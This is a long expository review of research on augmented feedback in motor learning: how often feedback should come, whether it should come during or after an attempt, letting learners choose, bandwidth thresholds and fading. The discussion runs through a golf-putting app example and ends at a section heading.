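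This tally overstates the case against the hypothesis, because Marschall and colleagues counted every non-significant result as a failure to confirm it, and small studies often miss real effects. Their evidence that researchers had readily read support into weak data is stronger. In a well-known 1989 paper, Wulf and Schmidt compared feedback on 67% of attempts with feedback on all of them and reported 23 results. Six were significant, and by Marschall and colleagues' count only one of the six fitted the reversal.

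The other reason was that the benefit appeared mainly under certain conditions. In studies with more than 90 practice attempts, people who had less feedback were 0.55 standard deviations better on late tests. In laboratory tasks, such as positioning a lever, the advantage was 0.38. Studies of sports skills showed no systematic pattern. Marschall and colleagues suggest that athletes can usually see for themselves what happened, so extra feedback matters less to them. They also suspect that people in many of the laboratory experiments had stopped improving after the first block or two of practice, after which feedback on every attempt could do little except prompt needless corrections.

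The review contradicts itself on which kind of learning benefits. Its abstract lists learning a movement's scale among the conditions for the reversal, but its results section reports no significant effect for that kind of learning on its own. The review therefore does little to support or undermine Wulf and Schmidt's distinction between pattern and scale.

McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) screened 1,662 articles for a later, much larger review, *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, which included 61 papers with 75 comparisons and 2,228 people. Reduced feedback had no significant effect during practice, on immediate tests or on delayed tests, and the effect did not differ significantly among the three. Results varied a great deal between studies, but none of the features that McKay and colleagues examined significantly explained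 the variation.

An earlier conference version of the analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, identified 74 eligible articles, but most lacked the necessary data. The team asked the original researchers for it and, where that failed, measured the error bars on published graphs. The final analysis covered 37 studies and 1,145 people. Reduced feedback gave a Hedges' g of 0.06 on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones. The guidance hypothesis predicts this kind of increase, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

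The 0.21 is almost the same as the 0.22 that Marschall and colleagues found. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both analyses drew on the same older literature, with the same gaps. In other parts of the field, filling such gaps has made effects smaller. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs* that small studies and selective publication had substantially exaggerated the benefits of letting learners control their practice and of raising their expectations. If the same happened here, 0.21 is more likely too high than too low.

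### Why the experiments were too small

If less feedback improves lasting skill by about 0.21 standard deviations, the number of people an experiment needs to detect that improvement depends on the statistical power researchers want. Power is the probability of finding a significant difference when one of a given size exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

Each of two equal groups needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g² people, which simplifies to 15.68 / g². The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, which counts differences in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power.

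| True difference (g) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.21 | 356 |

The 75 comparisons in McKay, Hussien and colleagues' review had about 30 people each on average, or 15 per group. Groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 1.0 standard deviation or more. That would be a very large effect for a change in how often people get feedback, with the average person taught with less feedback outperforming about 84% of those taught with more.

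An experiment with 15 people per group would detect a true difference of 0.21 standard deviations less than one time in ten. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.75 to count as significant, so any significant result would be at least three and a half times the true effect. If journals prefer significant results, readers will see a series of large benefits when the true benefit is small or possibly zero.

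McKay, Hussien and colleagues checked for this problem with a z-curve analysis, which estimates the power of a set of studies from the strength of their significant results. They concluded that the studies were severely underpowered. Marschall and colleagues had noticed the cause years earlier, when they found that none of the 40 studies they examined had based its sample size on a calculation of how many people it needed.

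Low statistical power weakens the evidence on both sides. Winstein and Schmidt's estimated effect of 0.67 is less convincing because an experiment of that size is likely to reach significance only when chance has inflated the estimate. Schmidt and Shapiro's non-significant comparison, with 16 people per group, provides almost no evidence about whether less feedback helps.

Pooling small studies is meant to overcome this. One experiment in which all 2,228 people took the same test would have measured the average effect to within about 0.08 standard deviations. But they were learning different tasks on different schedules, and the effects varied from study to study, so the average is much less certain. Pooling also can't recover unpublished results.

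### Better, just as good, or harmful?

People who want to reduce feedback might believe that less feedback teaches people better, that it teaches them just as well, or that frequent feedback harms them. The evidence for each claim is different.

The experiments don't establish that less feedback generally teaches better. Pooled estimates for delayed tests favor less feedback by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the largest review found no significant benefit. The claim is most plausible for long practice at simple tasks when people have no other way of knowing how they did. It has little support in sports skills, where learners can usually see the outcome.

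The claim that less feedback teaches just as well comes closest to fitting the data. Marschall and colleagues call this an "exoneration" of reduced feedback, because it means teachers needn't comment on every attempt. Neither review found that less feedback reduced lasting skill on average.

Still, failing to find a difference between two schedules doesn't prove that they are equal. To show that they are practically equal, researchers have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, as McKay recommends, and then show that the true difference lies within that limit. If the limit were 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment with 80% power would need about 430 people per group. None of the experiments described here came near that number.

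Whether frequent feedback harms learning depends on what it is compared with. It seems to help compared with no feedback at all, even after it stops. Schmidt and Shapiro had people swing a lever to "hit" a light moving towards them, a laboratory version of batting. People learned something without being told their scores, but those who were told learned more, and they kept that advantage on tests without scores ten minutes and two days later. Wulf and colleagues cite a 1999 balance experiment in which people who watched a live display of the platform they stood on also learned more than people who had no display.

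Nobody has shown that less feedback generally teaches better than frequent feedback. If it does, frequent feedback leaves people with less skill than they could have gained, and that loss would count as dependence. The clearest case of such a loss in these experiments comes from frequent physical guidance, which prevented learners' errors instead of reporting them.

Pupils probably lose little if their teacher comments on every third attempt instead of every one, which is useful for a teacher with a class of thirty. An app can easily comment on every attempt, so this finding gives its designers little reason to comment less often. They would need evidence that the extra comments harm learning, and there is little such evidence for a short report after each putt.

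## Should feedback come during or after the attempt, and should the learner choose?

On every putt, the golfer's phone could sound a tone while the putter is moving, or announce the result as soon as the ball stops or a few seconds later. It could also let the golfer choose when to get feedback. In simple laboratory tasks, timing seems to matter more than frequency, because people who practise with a live display often do badly without it. For about twenty years, letting learners choose seemed to help reliably, but most of the apparent benefit disappeared once researchers adjusted for selective publication.

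### Feedback during the movement

Concurrent feedback lets the learner correct an error while she is making it, whereas feedback after an attempt can only affect the next one. In the late 1990s Lai and Shea suggested that this difference could explain why experiments on feedback frequency disagreed so much. In their view, hearing a result afterwards might guide people too weakly to make them dependent. A live display guides them strongly, so it would test the guidance hypothesis better.

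A Texas A&M thesis, *Reduced frequency of concurrent feedback* (1999), describes a test of feedback given during the attempt. People tried to reproduce a five-second pattern of force shown on a monitor. Concurrent feedback guided them very effectively during practice, but they did extremely poorly without it. People who had received less frequent feedback depended on it less. Park, Shea and Wright published an article with almost the same title in 2000, apparently on the same experiments.

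Schmidt and Wulf reported in 1997 that feedback given during movement led to worse performance once the feedback stopped, and others have found the same since. In *Baseline GABA+ levels in areas associated with sensorimotor control*, a study of brain chemistry and learning, one group saw visual feedback while moving and another saw it after each trial. The group that saw it while moving did better in training but worse on tests without feedback.

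*Acoustic spectral feedback in vocal learning*, a review of visual feedback for singers, describes a group that trained with a live display for ten weeks. These singers did better than a control group during training, but the two groups had similar scores once the display was removed. The review presents this as a possible sign of dependence, although the singers who had used the display ended up no worse than the control group.

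### The grip-force experiment

The 2025 grip-force study, *Effects of self-control of feedback timing on motor learning*, compared live feedback with feedback after each attempt, and a third group of 14 chose between the two. All 42 young adults squeezed the cylinder for 30 seconds at a time, aiming for 100 grams of force for the first ten seconds, 400 for the next ten and 250 for the last ten. A metronome marked the changes.

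Everyone first made four attempts without feedback, then twelve practice attempts in three blocks of four. People in the third group chose live or later feedback before each attempt. Later feedback stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, so everyone saw feedback for the same length of time. A week later, everyone made four more attempts with no display.

The live group was the most accurate in every practice block but the least accurate a week later. The group that saw its results afterwards began with much larger errors and improved from block to block. The table shows average errors on the later test, with standard deviations in brackets, and how frustrated people said they felt during practice.

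| Feedback in practice | Error a week later (grams) | Frustration (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Live display | 11.0 (5.7) | 10 |
| After each attempt | 6.7 (3.6) | 43 |
| Learner's choice | 5.2 (2.4) | 36 |

Both of the other groups were significantly more accurate than the live group, and did not differ significantly from each other. The live group did not improve significantly from its first four attempts (p = 0.39), but it found the practice much less frustrating than the other groups did.

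The most likely reason is that people in the live group could trace a line without learning what 400 grams feels like, and the test required them to know. This matters a lot for grip force, which a person can control almost entirely by watching the screen. The movement was also very simple and practice was only twelve attempts, so the result may not apply to skills that take weeks to learn.

The people who could choose picked the live display on 61% of attempts in the first block, 45% in the second and 29% in the third. Nobody had told them which kind of feedback worked better. The shift fits the challenge point framework, since the task got easier for them as they practised. But the experimenters had told everyone at the start to expect a test without feedback a week later, which may have prompted people to practise without the live display.

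### Where a live display may help

Concurrent feedback looks better in some harder tasks. Sigrist and colleagues reported in 2015 that it helped people learn to row on a realistic simulator. But every group in that experiment had some kind of concurrent feedback, so it couldn't show whether people learn more this way than from feedback after the attempt. In 2013 the same team found that feedback after the attempt worked better for another rowing-type movement.

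The learner's ability may matter as much as the task. According to the grip-force paper, Yamamoto and colleagues found in 2019 that less skilled people benefited most from concurrent feedback when learning to shift their weight. In 2022 they found that a live display helped older adults learn to control their grip, though it had held young adults back in a similar task. The review of singing describes a study in which weaker singers got a clearer lasting benefit from visual feedback. Wulf and colleagues found that frequent concurrent feedback helped people on a ski simulator, but only 27 people took part.

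A beginner who sees only a result afterwards may not know what went wrong, but a live display lets her make something close to the right movement and feel what it is like. There was much less to discover in the grip task. This explanation is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from different tasks studied by different teams. To test it, researchers would have to give both kinds of feedback to beginners and experienced people on the same complex task, then test everyone without feedback.

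Many sensor-based coaches are meant for stroke patients. *The Use of Extrinsic Performance Feedback and Reward*, a review of research on arm recovery after stroke, found 15 studies that gave feedback during the movement and 15 that gave it afterward. None of them varied the timing without also changing something else about the feedback. In a 2017 study of sitting balance, Pellegrino and colleagues found that people with chronic stroke benefited less from training when they relied on a live display. A patient's difficulty with a movement is therefore not enough reason to assume that live feedback will suit them.

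### The youth football trial

In *Real-time feedback enhances motor learning and motivation in youth team sports*, He and Wei (2025) randomly assigned 60 footballers aged 12 to 15 to train with either a coach's spoken comments or an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view. The headset showed the ball's path, a target zone and the speed of each shot, with a delay of about 150 milliseconds. It also made a sound when a player missed the target path. Both groups did the same drills twice a week for eight weeks, then took tests at the end and again four weeks later.

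The headset group's shooting accuracy rose from 55% to 79%, and was still 77% four weeks later. The coached group went from 54% to 62% and stayed there. The headset group also improved more at passing and dribbling.

He and Wei don't say whether the players wore headsets during these tests, so the four-week follow-up can't count as a retention test. The trial would be good evidence that live feedback can build lasting skill if the players took the tests without headsets, but if the headset group wore them, it shows only that the headsets still helped while they were on.

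The trial wouldn't isolate the effect of timing in any case. The headset gave players different information than the coach did, probably much more of it, and they called the headset fun. They also trained three or four times a week at their clubs, which could have kept up their skills between the tests.

The trial's reporting also has problems. The abstract gives three weeks of training, but the methods section gives eight. He and Wei report that the headset group's shooting improved by 1.40 standard deviations, but the averages and standard deviations in the same table imply about 4.2, which is implausibly large for sixteen sessions. *Winning by design*, an editorial on technology in team sports, accepts the trial's results but notes that nobody has yet shown a benefit in matches.

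### Waiting, and guessing first

Feedback given after an attempt can also come too soon for learners to judge the attempt themselves. Schmidt and Shapiro tested this with 78 students, who made the one-second slide movement 90 times. One group saw their times on a timer the instant they finished. A second group waited eight seconds, and a third waited just as long but had to guess their errors first.

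The instant group improved fastest early in practice. Two days later, when no times were shown, its times varied by 167 milliseconds, compared with 142 for the group that only waited and 103 for the group that waited and guessed. The three groups differed significantly overall, but that doesn't show that waiting alone helps, because the biggest gap was between the instant group and the group that waited and guessed.

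When Schmidt and Shapiro repeated the experiment with 60 students, the instant group again had the largest bias two days later, at 120 milliseconds. The group that only waited did best, at 60 milliseconds, ahead of the group that guessed, at 78. Scores varied so much within each group that none of the differences were significant. In 1990 Swinnen, Schmidt and others argued that instant results degrade learning. Swinnen also reported that year that people learned less when they had to do an unrelated mental task between attempts. Both fit the idea that people use the seconds after an attempt to go over what they have just felt.

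Schmidt and Shapiro's own experiments gave mixed evidence on guessing. Among 64 students, guessing made no difference ten minutes after practice, but two days later those who had guessed were significantly less biased. Only the men had benefited. With a faster movement and 64 other students, guessing had no significant effect overall, and the women who guessed did worse than the women who didn't. Schmidt and Shapiro suspected that their comparison groups weren't really different. On a questionnaire after another experiment, most of the students who hadn't been asked to guess said they had done it anyway.

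Later experiments gave guessing more support. *Estimation of error followed by knowledge of results* describes an experiment by Guadagnoli and Kohl (2001) in which people learned to press with a set force. Some heard their result after every attempt and others after one attempt in five, and half of each group estimated their error first. On the retention test, the group that estimated its error and heard every result did best, and the group that heard every result without estimating did worst. The two groups that heard one result in five came in between. A study of children learning basketball free throws, with feedback on every attempt or on a third of them, found the same order.

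If this pattern is right, frequent feedback helps when the learner can check her own judgement against it and does harm when it replaces that judgement. This might also explain some of the disagreement between the frequency experiments, since people in some of them may have judged their own attempts without being asked.

*Estimation of error followed by knowledge of results* also reports a new experiment with 52 students, who heard their results after every attempt or every second attempt. Students who estimated their errors learned more at both frequencies. The significance tests have more degrees of freedom than 52 students with one score each would allow, so they may overstate the certainty of the result.

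Margraf, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of augmented feedback delay on neural correlates of feedback processing*, looked for this kind of self-checking by recording the electrical brain activity of 33 people making lever movements, with feedback after either 1.5 or 7 seconds. They expected the longer delay to strengthen the signals people produce when they notice their own errors, but they couldn't find those signals in the recordings. The brain's response to the feedback itself was stronger after the shorter delay, perhaps because people relied on the feedback more or just remembered the movement better. Neither explanation shows which delay leads to more learning.

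A golf app could easily use the guessing idea by having the golfer say, after each putt, whether she thinks she left the putter face open before showing her the angle.

### Why choosing seemed to help

Self-controlled feedback is feedback given when the learner asks for it. Christopher Janelle and colleagues published the first experiments on it in 1995 and 1997. *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* (McKay, Yantha and colleagues, 2022) describes the 1997 experiment, in which people threw tennis balls at a target with their weaker hand on two days. The experimenter picked out the worst fault in a throw, showed it on video and explained how to correct it.

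One group of 12 could ask for this help whenever they liked. Each person in a second group was paired with someone in the first and received the help on the same throws. A third group got a summary after every five throws, and a fourth learned only where the ball had landed. On a later test, the group that chose when to get help threw more accurately and with better form than the other three.

One of the two main explanations is that people ask for feedback when they can use it. Suzete Chiviacowsky and Wulf found in 2002 that learners tend to ask after attempts that went well, perhaps to confirm a movement that felt right. In 2014, Michael Carter and colleagues found that choosing helped people who could decide after an attempt but not those who had to decide before it. In a later experiment, Carter and Diane Ste-Marie gave people another task before they decided, and most of the benefit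 disappeared.

The other explanation is that choosing motivates people because they like being in charge. Lewthwaite and colleagues reported in 2015 that people learned more when they chose things that couldn't inform them about the task, such as the colour of their golf balls. But Carter and Ste-Marie found in 2017 that people who chose when to get feedback learned more than people who chose the colour of an arm wrap and which video game to play afterwards.

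### How much does choosing help?

Both explanations assume that choosing helps. McKay and colleagues checked this by collecting experiments that compared people who had a choice with yoked partners and tested them at least a day later. They had the data they needed from 52 experiments, with 2,061 people. The simple average was a benefit of g = 0.44, but the benefit appeared only in the published experiments, not in the unpublished ones, which came from theses.

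They then fitted a model that estimates how much more likely significant results are to appear in the literature than non-significant ones, and corrects the average for that difference. This reduced the estimated benefit to g = 0.107 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.18). The interval excludes zero, but it depends on the model's assumptions about how results go missing. McKay and colleagues concluded that the benefit is small and that researchers can't yet distinguish it from zero.

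Another analysis covered only the significant results. If an effect is real, very small p-values should be more common than p-values just under 0.05. The published results didn't show enough of this pattern to count as evidence for a benefit. Some articles reported enough data to calculate an effect for only one measure, and that was the only measure with a significant result.

McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2023) estimated that experiments on self-controlled practice had an average statistical power of about 6%. An experiment would give a significant result 5% of the time even if there were no effect, so these experiments were barely more likely to detect a benefit than to produce a false positive. Larger experiments have found little or no benefit. St. Germain and colleagues (2023) found that people who chose their feedback schedules learned no more than partners who were given the same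 schedules, and McKay and Ste-Marie's golf-putting experiment found at most a trivial benefit from choosing the ball's colour.

In the second experiment of the 2025 grip-force study, 17 people chose between live and later feedback before each attempt, and 17 yoked partners got the same sequence without choosing. The two groups did about equally well in practice, but a week later the choosers had an average error of 4.9 grams (standard deviation 2.3), compared with 8.6 (3.3) for their partners. This difference, a g of about 1.27, is roughly twelve times the corrected average effect. The choosers also felt more competent after practice.

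With 17 people in each group, an experiment would detect a true benefit of 0.107 only about 6% of the time, and would greatly exaggerate it whenever it did. But chance alone would very rarely turn 0.107 into 1.27. Letting people choose may matter more here than in most of the earlier experiments, because live and later feedback taught such different things in this task, and people could drop the live display when they were ready. The result may also fail to replicate, and given how poorly this literature has held up, it would be unwise to rely on one experiment with 34 people.

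No app needs to give one person another person's schedule, so the yoked partners are a less useful comparison for a designer than the simplest alternative, which is giving everyone feedback after each attempt. In the first experiment, the people who chose had an average error of 5.2 grams, and those who always got feedback afterwards had 6.7. The difference favours choosing, with a g of about 0.5, but the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 1.2.

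### Choosing the timing for a coach

The table suggests where a designer might start with three kinds of learner.

| Learner | Timing to try first | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone practising a simple movement she can already make | After the attempt, following a short pause and a guess | Fairly high that a constant live display is worse; low on the pause; moderate on the guess |
| A beginner at a complex movement | A live display on some attempts and none on others | Low, because experiments disagree and few compare the two directly |
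| A patient relearning a movement after a stroke | Either, with regular tests without feedback | Very low |

For the golfer, this means no tone during the stroke unless she is too new to putting to make a reasonable stroke without one. Asking her to guess first takes a few seconds per putt and has little obvious downside, so it is worth trying despite the imperfect evidence.

Designers can let learners choose when they get feedback because learners like having the choice, but shouldn't expect them to learn much more as a result. The live display was the least frustrating option in the grip-force study, and some learners may keep it on, as some students switch off the limits on an AI tutor. Participants in that study moved away from the display, but they knew they would have to manage without it a week later. An app that offers the choice should tell users that they will be tested without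 the display, and then test them.

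## When should a coach say nothing about an error?

A phone that comments after putts still needs a rule for which ones to comment on. One option is bandwidth feedback, which gives the learner augmented feedback only when her error falls outside a set range, called the band. With a band of 20 cm, the golfer's phone would report a putt that stops 35 cm past the hole and stay silent about one that stops 12 cm past.

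Small experiments on bandwidth feedback, in which a coach comments only on errors above a threshold, suggest that silence makes people more consistent if they know it means "good enough". Simple arithmetic also shows how comments on small errors can make a learner worse, and why a threshold makes comments rarer as she improves.

### What silence means

*Cognitive learning strategies to mimic knowledge of results manipulation* (Kirazci, 1998) describes a 1988 experiment in which Sherwood had people bend an elbow rapidly, aiming to finish the movement in exactly 200 milliseconds. One group heard its time after every attempt. A second group heard it only after missing by more than 5% (10 milliseconds), and a third only after missing by more than 10% (20 milliseconds). The 5% group got feedback on 54.5% of attempts and the 10% group on 31.4%.

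The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly during practice or on the later test without feedback. But on that test, the 10% group's times varied less than those of the group that had heard every result.

Sherwood's 10% group got less feedback, and it also knew that silence meant a good attempt. Either could have made its movements steadier. Lee and Carnahan (1990), in *Bandwidth Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning*, tested the two separately. People made 60 attempts at an arm movement with a target time of 500 milliseconds, and heard their results only when they missed by more than 5% or 10%. Each was paired with a yoked control, who heard results on the same attempts but had no reason to think that silence meant success.

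The people with a band improved more in practice than their partners and were steadier on a test of 20 attempts without feedback. Less frequent feedback alone can't explain this, because both groups got feedback equally often. However, the test came only five minutes after practice, so it may have measured temporary effects. The partners were also at a disadvantage because their feedback was timed to somebody else's errors and often came when they had little to correct.

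An experiment by Badets and Blandin (2005), *Observational Learning*, avoids that second problem. People watched a model practise and heard the model's results only when its performance fell outside the band. The yoked group heard results on the same attempts, but nobody told them that these were only the bad ones. When the observers tried the task themselves, ten minutes and 24 hours later, those who knew that silence meant a good attempt were less variable and, to a smaller extent, more accurate.

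A band might also help simply by making the goal easier, since "about 500 milliseconds" is less demanding than "exactly 500". Lee and Maraj (1994) tested this in *Effects of Bandwidth Goals and Bandwidth Knowledge of Results on Motor Learning* by giving some people an exact target time and others a range. Within each group, some people got bandwidth feedback and the rest got their exact results. Bandwidth feedback helped with both kinds of goal.

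These results agree less than they seem to. Kirazci notes that Lee and Carnahan found a significant benefit for consistency but not for accuracy, while Lee and Maraj found the opposite. Chance could explain why a different measure was significant in each study. The samples were also small. Marschall and colleagues list between 20 and 24 people for each of four bandwidth experiments from 1993 to 1996, including Lee and Maraj's. With that many people split into two groups, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more.

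### Harder tasks and changing thresholds

*Using Bandwidth Knowledge of Results to Alter Relative Frequencies* (Goodwin and Meeuwsen, 1995) reports the experiment closest to our golfer's case. The researchers randomly assigned 120 people to four groups for a hundred practice putts. One group heard every result, and another heard a result only after missing the target distance by more than 10%. For a third group, that threshold fell from 20% to 5% during practice, and for the fourth it rose from zero to 20%.

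Marschall and colleagues report that the group told every result did best in practice, while the group with the fixed 10% band, which got the least feedback, did best on both the immediate and the late retention test. Widening the band is a way to fade feedback, and here it did no better than a fixed band. With about 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

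For a more complex skill, a coach can decide which errors to ignore by their importance instead of their size. Sadowski, Mastalerz and Niznikowski (2013), in *Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill*, worked with 30 young acrobats learning a round-off followed by a tucked backward somersault. Each boy made 640 attempts over sixteen weeks. The coach corrected every error for 15 of them. For the other 15, the coach corrected only errors in four key body positions, such as take-off and landing, which 26 coaches had helped to choose.

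The boys who heard only about key errors got about 5.5 corrections per session, compared with 7.9 for the others. Judges scored them 6% higher a day after training ended and 7% higher after a week. Sadowski and colleagues reported these gaps as more than three standard deviations, a very large effect for leaving out 30% of a coach's corrections, probably because the boys in each group were so alike. The experiment can't show whether the boys gained from hearing less or from hearing about the right things, because no group got 5.5 corrections about errors picked at random.

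Other tests have found no lasting difference. Smit, Spruit and colleagues (2016), in *Improving training of laparoscopic tissue manipulation skills*, trained 51 medical students to handle artificial tissue with keyhole-surgery instruments. One group always saw a bar showing how much force they were using. A second saw the bar only when their force went above 5.3 newtons, and a third saw it for longer in each successive trial.

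Right after training, with the bar off, the students who had always seen it used about half as much average force as the students with the threshold. The paper's abstract and results section both report this, though one sentence in its discussion reverses it. A week later the three groups did not differ significantly. Smit and colleagues prefer the threshold because it distracts trainees less and adapts to their progress. That is reasonable if the methods teach equally well, but groups of 16 to 18 are too small to establish that.

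Splitting one movement into parts, each with its own band, may cancel the benefit. In *Effects of bandwidth knowledge of results by components* (Lucas, Carvalho and Ugrinowitsch, 2019), students pressed four keys in 900 milliseconds with a set rhythm. One group saw the error for each of the three intervals. The other saw a zero, meaning "correct", for any interval within 15% of its goal. A day later the groups did not differ significantly. Lucas and colleagues suspect that getting both "correct" and "20% too long" after one attempt is hard to use, especially because the total time was fixed, so lengthening one interval meant shortening another.

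Kirazci tested whether learners could ignore small errors themselves. Eighteen students practised knocking down two small barriers in one second. Six received every result, six received only results more than 5% off, and six received every result but were told to ignore those within 5%. The groups did not differ significantly, but with six people in each, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

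The experiments also disagree on how wide the band should be. In Sherwood's experiment the wider band gave steadier performance, but *Thin bandwidth knowledge of results (KR) improves performance consistency* compared several widths on a keypad sequence and favours a narrow one. A percentage that suits one task may be far too strict for another, because people naturally vary more in some tasks than in others.

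### The arithmetic of over-correction

One way frequent feedback might do harm is by prompting learners to correct random errors. Suppose the golfer's aim is right, and each putt misses by a random amount with standard deviation *s*. Call the random error on one putt e₁ and on the next e₂. If the phone reports e₁ and she corrects for all of it, she moves her aim by −e₁, and the next putt misses by e₂ − e₁.

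When two random errors are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so the variance of her putts is 2*s*². If *s* is 10 cm, responding to accurate feedback raises the standard deviation of her putts by 41%, to 14.1 cm.

A real sensor adds its own error. If that error is also random, with standard deviation *m*, she corrects for it along with her own scatter, and the variance becomes 2*s*² + *m*². If *s* and *m* are both 10 cm, the standard deviation is the square root of 300, or 17.3 cm.

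This example is simplified, because real learners correct for only part of an error. Kirazci describes an experiment by Fazey (1986) in which people ignored results that were implausibly far from their usual performance. If the golfer corrects for half of each reported error, the variance of her putts settles at *s*² + (*s*² + *m*²)/3, and the damage is much smaller.

| Share of each error corrected | Perfect sensor | Sensor with 10 cm of random error |
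|---|---|---|
| None | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Half | 11.5 cm | 12.9 cm |
| All | 14.1 cm | 17.3 cm |

Correcting nothing looks best only because her aim was right to begin with. If her aim is off by a distance *b*, her average squared error is *b*² + *s*² if she leaves it alone and 2*s*² + *m*² if she corrects fully after one putt. A full correction therefore reduces her average squared error only when *b*² is larger than *s*² + *m*². With both kinds of scatter at 10 cm, her aim has to be off by more than 14.1 cm, which gives a designer a rough scale for the threshold.

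### Why a threshold fades by itself

A faded schedule makes feedback rarer as practice goes on, whether or not the learner has improved, while a threshold makes it rarer only if she improves. The table shows how often a learner would hear feedback if her errors followed a bell curve and the sensor were accurate.

| How far off her aim is | Band of 1 *s* | Band of 2 *s* | Band of 3 *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
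| Not at all | 32% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1 *s* | 52% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 *s* | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| 3 *s* | 98% | 84% | 50% |

With a band of one *s*, a golfer whose aim is off by 2 *s* gets feedback on about 84% of her putts. Once she has fixed her aim, that falls to about 32% without anyone having to programme a schedule. If her aim slips again a month later, the feedback becomes more frequent again.

The 32% of putts that the phone still reports are all false alarms, since her aim is right and the errors are chance. These are also her largest errors, so correcting for them does the most harm. If she fully corrects for every reported putt, the standard deviation of her next putt is 13.4 cm, hardly better than the 14.1 cm with no band. A band of two *s* lowers it to 11.2 cm. A narrow band therefore cuts the number of comments by two thirds but removes little of the over-correction. It would help more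 to advise her to correct only part of each error, or to have the phone comment only after two or three misses on the same side.

Whether the comments fade also depends on how the system updates the band. In *Reduced Brain Complexity During the Execution of a Sequential Arm Movement* (Piskin, Margraf and colleagues, 2026), 38 students practised a lever movement 192 times in each of five sessions. After every attempt they saw their error with a green band over it, and they won points for landing inside the band. The researchers kept resetting the band to the median of the person's earlier errors, so about half of all attempts counted as good however skilled the person became. That suits a study of how people respond to success and failure, but a coach that stayed silent inside such a band would keep commenting on about half of all attempts indefinitely.

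*Effect of Extrinsic Reward on Motor Plasticity during Skill Learning* describes a success threshold that was set for each person and kept for the rest of the experiment. Each person made 20 calibration attempts, and the researchers set the threshold so that 35% of those attempts would have passed. Learners who improve pass a fixed threshold more often, so a coach built this way would gradually say less.

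### Setting the band for one learner

To set the band for our golfer, the phone could record twenty putts and calculate the standard deviation of its readings. It should not comment during these putts, because over-correcting in response would make her scatter look larger than it is. The readings contain the sensor's random error as well as her own, so their standard deviation is the square root of *s*² + *m*². If both are 10 cm, the phone will measure about 14 cm without needing either figure separately. A sensible starting band is one to two times the measured standard deviation. No experiment described here has tested this method against a fixed percentage.

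Twenty putts give only a rough estimate of the golfer's spread. If the readings have a standard deviation of 14 cm, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 20 cm, so the phone should measure it again later. But if the phone narrows the band of errors it ignores every time she gets steadier, its comments will never become less frequent. It could stop narrowing the band once it covers only errors that don't matter, such as misses that leave an easy second putt.

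This method doesn't catch an error that the sensor makes every time. If the phone always reads 15 cm long, the error won't make its readings more scattered, and the golfer will learn to leave her putts short. She also needs to know whether silence means a good putt or one that the phone failed to record. A quiet click for each recorded putt would be enough.

The main danger of a wide band is that it hides a real fault. Suppose the sensor is accurate, *s* is 10 cm, and the golfer hits her putts 10 cm too far on average. With a band of 20 cm, she hears about only 16% of them and may take the silence on the rest as approval of a stroke that needs work.

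The average of ten putts can reveal such a fault because it varies much less than a single putt. Its standard deviation is 10 divided by the square root of ten, or 3.2 cm. If the phone comments whenever that average is more than 6.3 cm from the target, it will catch her 10 cm fault about 88% of the time and wrongly comment on a golfer with perfect aim only about 5% of the time. The phone can use a wide band for single putts and a narrow one for the average, so that it tells her about a consistent fault without commenting on every stroke.

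### Errors to flag every time

Unlike a missed putt, locking the elbows under a heavy bar can injure a lifter on a single attempt. Basing the range of errors a coach ignores on how much her own movements vary would be dangerous, because the more they varied, the larger the errors the coach would tolerate.

For *FlexGuard*, Keelawat, Nere and colleagues (2025) ran nine workshops in which a trainer and a beginner built rough feedback devices from braces, straps and inflatable wedges and tested them during exercise. They based some of their proposed triggers for feedback on general coaching knowledge, such as standard joint angles, and others on the individual's body or fatigue. Most trainers wanted a firm limit when the elbows begin to lock in a bench press. When an arm was only drifting out of line, one trainer gradually inflated a wedge, giving the beginner a chance to correct herself before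 the pressure grew. The researchers collected opinions but did not measure whether the devices improved learning or reduced injuries.

Smit and colleagues' threshold of 5.3 newtons is a safety limit, because they took it from research on the force that damages tissue. An unreliable sensor is a reason to sound a safety alarm earlier, whereas in teaching it is a reason to widen the band of error that gets no feedback, so that the learner doesn't try to correct sensor noise. For example, if a force sensor has a random error of 0.3 newtons, an alarm set at 5.3 would miss half of the pushes that are exactly at the limit. An alarm set at 4.7 would catch about 98% of them, but it would also give more false alarms.

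A strength-training app could use a fixed limit for the elbows and a personal tolerance band for everything else. If it detects several errors at once, it should report a dangerous one first. If the alarm sounds on most lifts, a lighter weight would help the lifter more than further alarms.

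## What happened when machines faded their own guidance?

A coach with a fixed threshold comments less often as the learner improves, but each comment is as strong as before. Some newer systems weaken the help itself, for example by making a demonstration fainter or a corrective push gentler. Designers time this in two main ways. On a fixed timetable, the help weakens after a set amount of practice, however the learner is doing. With performance-based fading, the system scores the learner's attempts, weakens the help when the scores improve and strengthens it when they get worse.

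Suppose our golfer wears glasses that draw the ideal path of the putter on the ground. On a timetable, the line would get fainter after every ten putts. With performance-based fading, it would get fainter while she kept the putter on it and brighter when she strayed. A timetable may remove the line before a slow learner is ready, or keep it too long for a quick one. Performance-based fading avoids that problem, but it depends on putts she makes with the line in view. She could follow the line perfectly without having learned to putt, and this would show only once the line was too faint to follow.

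In 2026, researchers published trials of a piano tutor that fades its guidance based on the learner's performance and a resuscitation trainer that fades it on a timetable. Both trials favoured fading, but neither shows much about lasting skill, because the piano study tested people after only ten minutes and the resuscitation study found a very small difference after a month.

### A piano tutor that fades on performance

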